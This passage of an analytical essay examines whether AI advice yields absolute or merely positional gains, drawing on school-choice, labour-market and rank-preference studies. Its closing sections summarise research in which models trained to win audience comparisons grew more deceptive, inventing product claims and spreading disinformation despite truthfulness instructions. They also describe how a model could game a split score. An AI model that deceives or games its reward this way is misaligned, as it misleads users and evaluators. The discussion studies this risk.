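The absolute part for low-income families is an estimated 0.54 points, though the true value could be zero. The remaining 0.76 points of the 1.30-point gap only approximate the positional part, because the gap was measured in a market where some families already had the information. Some of those 0.76 points are harm that uninformed families had already suffered, and the rest are an advantage that informed families would lose if everyone else caught up.

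The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that Munro knows the matching rules, which is reasonable for a public algorithm. The second is that informed and uninformed families are alike once the method adjusts for their recorded characteristics. This is less certain, because parents who take an interest in schools may both seek out information and apply to better schools. The third is that a family's list doesn't depend on what other families know. If parents copy well-informed neighbours, the estimate will be wrong, and it will be too low if having more informed neighbours always makes families rank good schools higher. The method also leaves out any response by the schools.

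Most job and financial markets have no central algorithm, so a researcher has to estimate how prices or wages would respond. Munro, Kuang and Wager show in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) that an ordinary trial measures the effect on the people treated while prices stay fixed. Estimating the effect on everyone else also requires knowing how much the treatment changes demand, how far demand moves the price, and how much the price affects people.

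The earlier stock tip shows why. Each follower buys 100 shares, and every 1,000 followers raise the price by $1. With 5,000 followers, each gains $500, and so does one more person who joins them. An individual trial would record only her gain. But her purchase also raises the price by a tenth of a cent, which costs each of the other 5,000 followers 10 cents. Their combined loss is $500, so followers as a group gain nothing from her joining.

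Wages can cause the same problem over a longer period. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes a trial that offers a few school leavers a subsidy to attend college. The trial would show how many more enrol at current graduate wages. If everyone got the subsidy, the extra graduates would push those wages down, so fewer people would enrol than the trial suggested. The paper cites 1998 research in which ignoring this effect makes the estimate wrong by about a factor of ten.

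Companies often have only totals. *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data* (2026) proposes a way for a ride-hailing company to test a subsidy on some of a city's passengers and estimate how total sales would change if every passenger got it. The method models how the subsidy changes supply and demand over time. A job site could try something similar, but if its model left out an important response, such as employers raising their standards, more data wouldn't correct the error.

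### Estimating the share advised

All these methods work better if the evaluator knows how many competitors already have the advice. The number of people who use a chatbot is only a starting point for estimating this, because some users ignore its advice and those who follow it may have received different suggestions.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for similar jobs, 400 of them ask a chatbot where to apply, and 65% of those, or 260 people, act on the answer. That is roughly the share who reported following career advice in the British trial. If half of the 260 were told to try the same employer, 130 will apply there. Half is a plausible guess, given how often models' answers matched in the simple naming tests, but nobody has measured the rate for this kind of question.

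Some of those 130 would have applied anyway. In New York, Chiang and colleagues found that 16.4% of students who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme, but 10.5% of similar students who received none applied to a programme the method would have recommended to them. The advice therefore changed the behaviour of only about 6% of those who received it, which is just over a third of those who applied to a recommended programme. If the same share of the job seekers applied because of the advice, the chatbot would have sent the employer about 47 extra applicants, not 130. The British trial had no comparison group to show how many people would have taken the same career steps without advice, so its 65% may greatly overstate the effect.

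Similarity matters much less for advice about how to apply than for advice about where to apply. If 260 people polish their letters, they outrank those who don't, even if no two letters share a sentence. An evaluator should therefore set the share advised at 26% for a letter-writing tip and between about 5% and 13% for the tip about one employer.

Each of these figures has to cover the people who actually compete with one another. A national survey of chatbot use may badly understate use among recent graduates who want office jobs. In the earlier Danish programme, the estimated share rose from at most 8% to about 30% under a different assumption about who was competing.

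### Outcomes that people value by rank

Up to this point, a job or a krone has counted the same whatever other people have. But satisfaction can also depend on rank.

Surveys try to measure how much rank matters by asking people to choose between having more than others and having more in total. In *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in vacation time. In *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), they found that health and safety were among the outcomes where rank mattered least. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes both results.

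In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between being ahead of others and being better off in absolute terms. For example, they could earn €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000, or €4,000 while others earned €6,000, at the same prices. About 33% preferred the lower income. The share choosing to be ahead was 25% for leisure and 16% for debt. A child's IQ was the only outcome for which more people chose being ahead than being better off in absolute terms. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on almost every outcome, which suggests that the questions measure concern about rank.

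The results depend on how researchers ask the question. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran five experiments with 4,934 Americans in total. In the experiments about income, people chose between situations that differed in their own income, the average income, and what others believed they earned. When asked directly, people on average preferred to seem poorer. When the researchers paid them for correctly predicting what most people would choose, the answers implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to seem 1% richer, and 0.164% to make the average income 1% lower.

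By a rough calculation from those figures, if one person gets a 1% raise and others know about it, the raise is worth about 1.26% of income to her, because she also benefits from seeming richer. If everyone gets the same raise, it is worth about 1.10%. About an eighth of its value therefore depends on other people not getting it. In a 2005 estimate, about 45% of the value of extra income came from the improvement in relative income, so the size of this effect is still very uncertain.

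People also don't always want others to have less. In the experiments about grades, they wanted to be seen as having high grades, but preferred their peers to get better grades too. So advice that helps a whole class learn more might be worth more to each student than advice that helps only one.

Even the ranking of outcomes is disputed. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that rank mattered for vacations and insurance too, and that people also cared about the absolute quality of their own cars and houses. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the surveys' conclusion altogether, arguing that people's actual choices show that they pursue real rather than relative income. By contrast, *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, which covers 109 nations, found that when the analysis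 included both income rank and absolute income, only rank predicted people's positive and negative feelings. That is a correlation, and people with a high rank may differ in other ways.

Frank argues that waste arises because people value some things more by rank than others, and neglect those they value less by rank, such as free time, to compete for the rest. An evaluator who scores advice only on income could make the same mistake. Scoring health, safety and free time as well would be sensible, since gains in these are less likely to lose their value when others share them. But a survey of how much people care about rank can't show whether places are limited. People may care little about how their treatment compares with their neighbours' and still be competing with them for the same hospital appointment.

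### Whether the positional part should count

Suppose an evaluator has split the score and found that nearly all of it is positional. People disagree about what to do next.

One option is to drop the positional part, on the grounds that it only moves benefits from one person to another. Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* supports going further. Frank argues that many positional effects impose large economic costs, not just hurt feelings, on others who can't easily avoid them, and that governments could discourage these effects with charges like those on water pollution. The equivalent for an outcome score would be to subtract competitors' losses from users' gains.

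The opposite view is that an adviser owes loyalty to the person asking, and so should count whatever that person gains. A career coach doesn't hold back a good interview tip because another candidate might suffer, and few people would hire one who did. But loyalty doesn't justify using the low-share gain of 18,412 kroner, because a Danish job seeker gained only about 1,121 kroner from having the suggestions once 66% of her rivals had advice.

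Loyalty to each user is harder to defend when one company advises competing users. If all 100 applicants for ten jobs use the same chatbot, they would all be better off if the company gave the tip to nobody, because their chances would be the same and they would avoid the work of following it. But if 60 of them instead got the tip from rival chatbots, the other 40 would each have a 6.25% chance without it and a 10% chance with it, and a company that withheld it would be failing its own users. The case for withholding the tip therefore depends on how much of the market the company advises and whether its competitors would also withhold it.

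An AI company can give a tip to anyone who asks for it, but leave out the positional part of the gain when it decides what to train its models to recommend or tells the public how much good they do. That respects the user's interests without counting a gain that comes at other people's expense as a benefit to society.

A third view is that it matters who gains. A planner that moves a university place to a family that couldn't afford a consultant may do good even if the total number of places stays the same. An outcome score can reflect this with weights, for example by counting a place at a good school as 1.5 for a low-income family and 1 for any other. The Chilean estimate of 0.54 percentage points means 54 more places per 10,000 low-income families. If all 54 came from better-off families, the weighted score would rise by 27 and an unweighted score would stay the same.

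Weighting requires the evaluator to know who lost, which is usually the hardest thing to find out, and a company has no obvious authority to choose the weights. It can also lead to uncomfortable recommendations. Munro estimates that informing only selected families would raise low-income families' access to good schools by 1.8 points, over three times as much as informing everyone. But that would mean withholding basic facts about schools from other parents, which Munro doubts would be desirable or fair.

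### What a model may learn from a positional score

The choice matters more if a company trains its model on the score. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a score that rewards beating rivals will favour any method that works, including dishonest ones.

El and Zou tested something close to this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

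This reward is purely positional, because one message can win only if another loses. If two sellers both used the trained model, each would win half the time, just as before. Against the untrained model, trained models won up to 57.5% of comparisons. Real people also chose the product descriptions from one version of the trained Llama 520 times out of 925.

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but some became less so. Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation 1.7% of the time before training and 4.8% after training that included readers' comments. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Across both models, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

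Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. El and Zou report in their abstract that sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14%, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is a relative increase, from only 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. A model checked the pitches three times, and twice it flagged the same number from the trained model as from the untrained one. When the researchers described the simulated readers by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

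El and Zou also didn't test a model that earned its reward without a rival. A seller with no competitors can profit from a false claim too, so the experiment doesn't show that the positional part of the reward caused the dishonesty. It does show that training on an audience's choices can produce dishonesty even when the instructions forbid it. A career adviser trained on interview invitations might similarly learn to tell applicants to exaggerate their experience, though nobody has run that experiment.

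Splitting the score before training would remove some of the incentive to pursue positional gains. A company could reward its model for total hires in a whole town instead of hires among its users, so that taking a job from a rival wouldn't raise the score. But the model would have far fewer results to learn from. Denmark had 92,098 people in its trial but only 98 municipalities, and each result took a year. Estimating the split would be easier, but the model would then score best by finding advice whose harm the estimate missed. If the company tracked only rival applicants in the same town, for example, the model could score well by helping users take jobs from people in the next one.

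Scoring outcomes later might reduce the reward for dishonesty. El and Zou suggest that real users may penalize invented claims that simulated readers can't check. A buyer can return the case if it isn't silicone, and an employer may dismiss someone who can't do the work. A score that counted only jobs lasting a year would give less credit to exaggeration than one that counted interviews, but it would still give credit when an honest applicant took a job from someone equally good.
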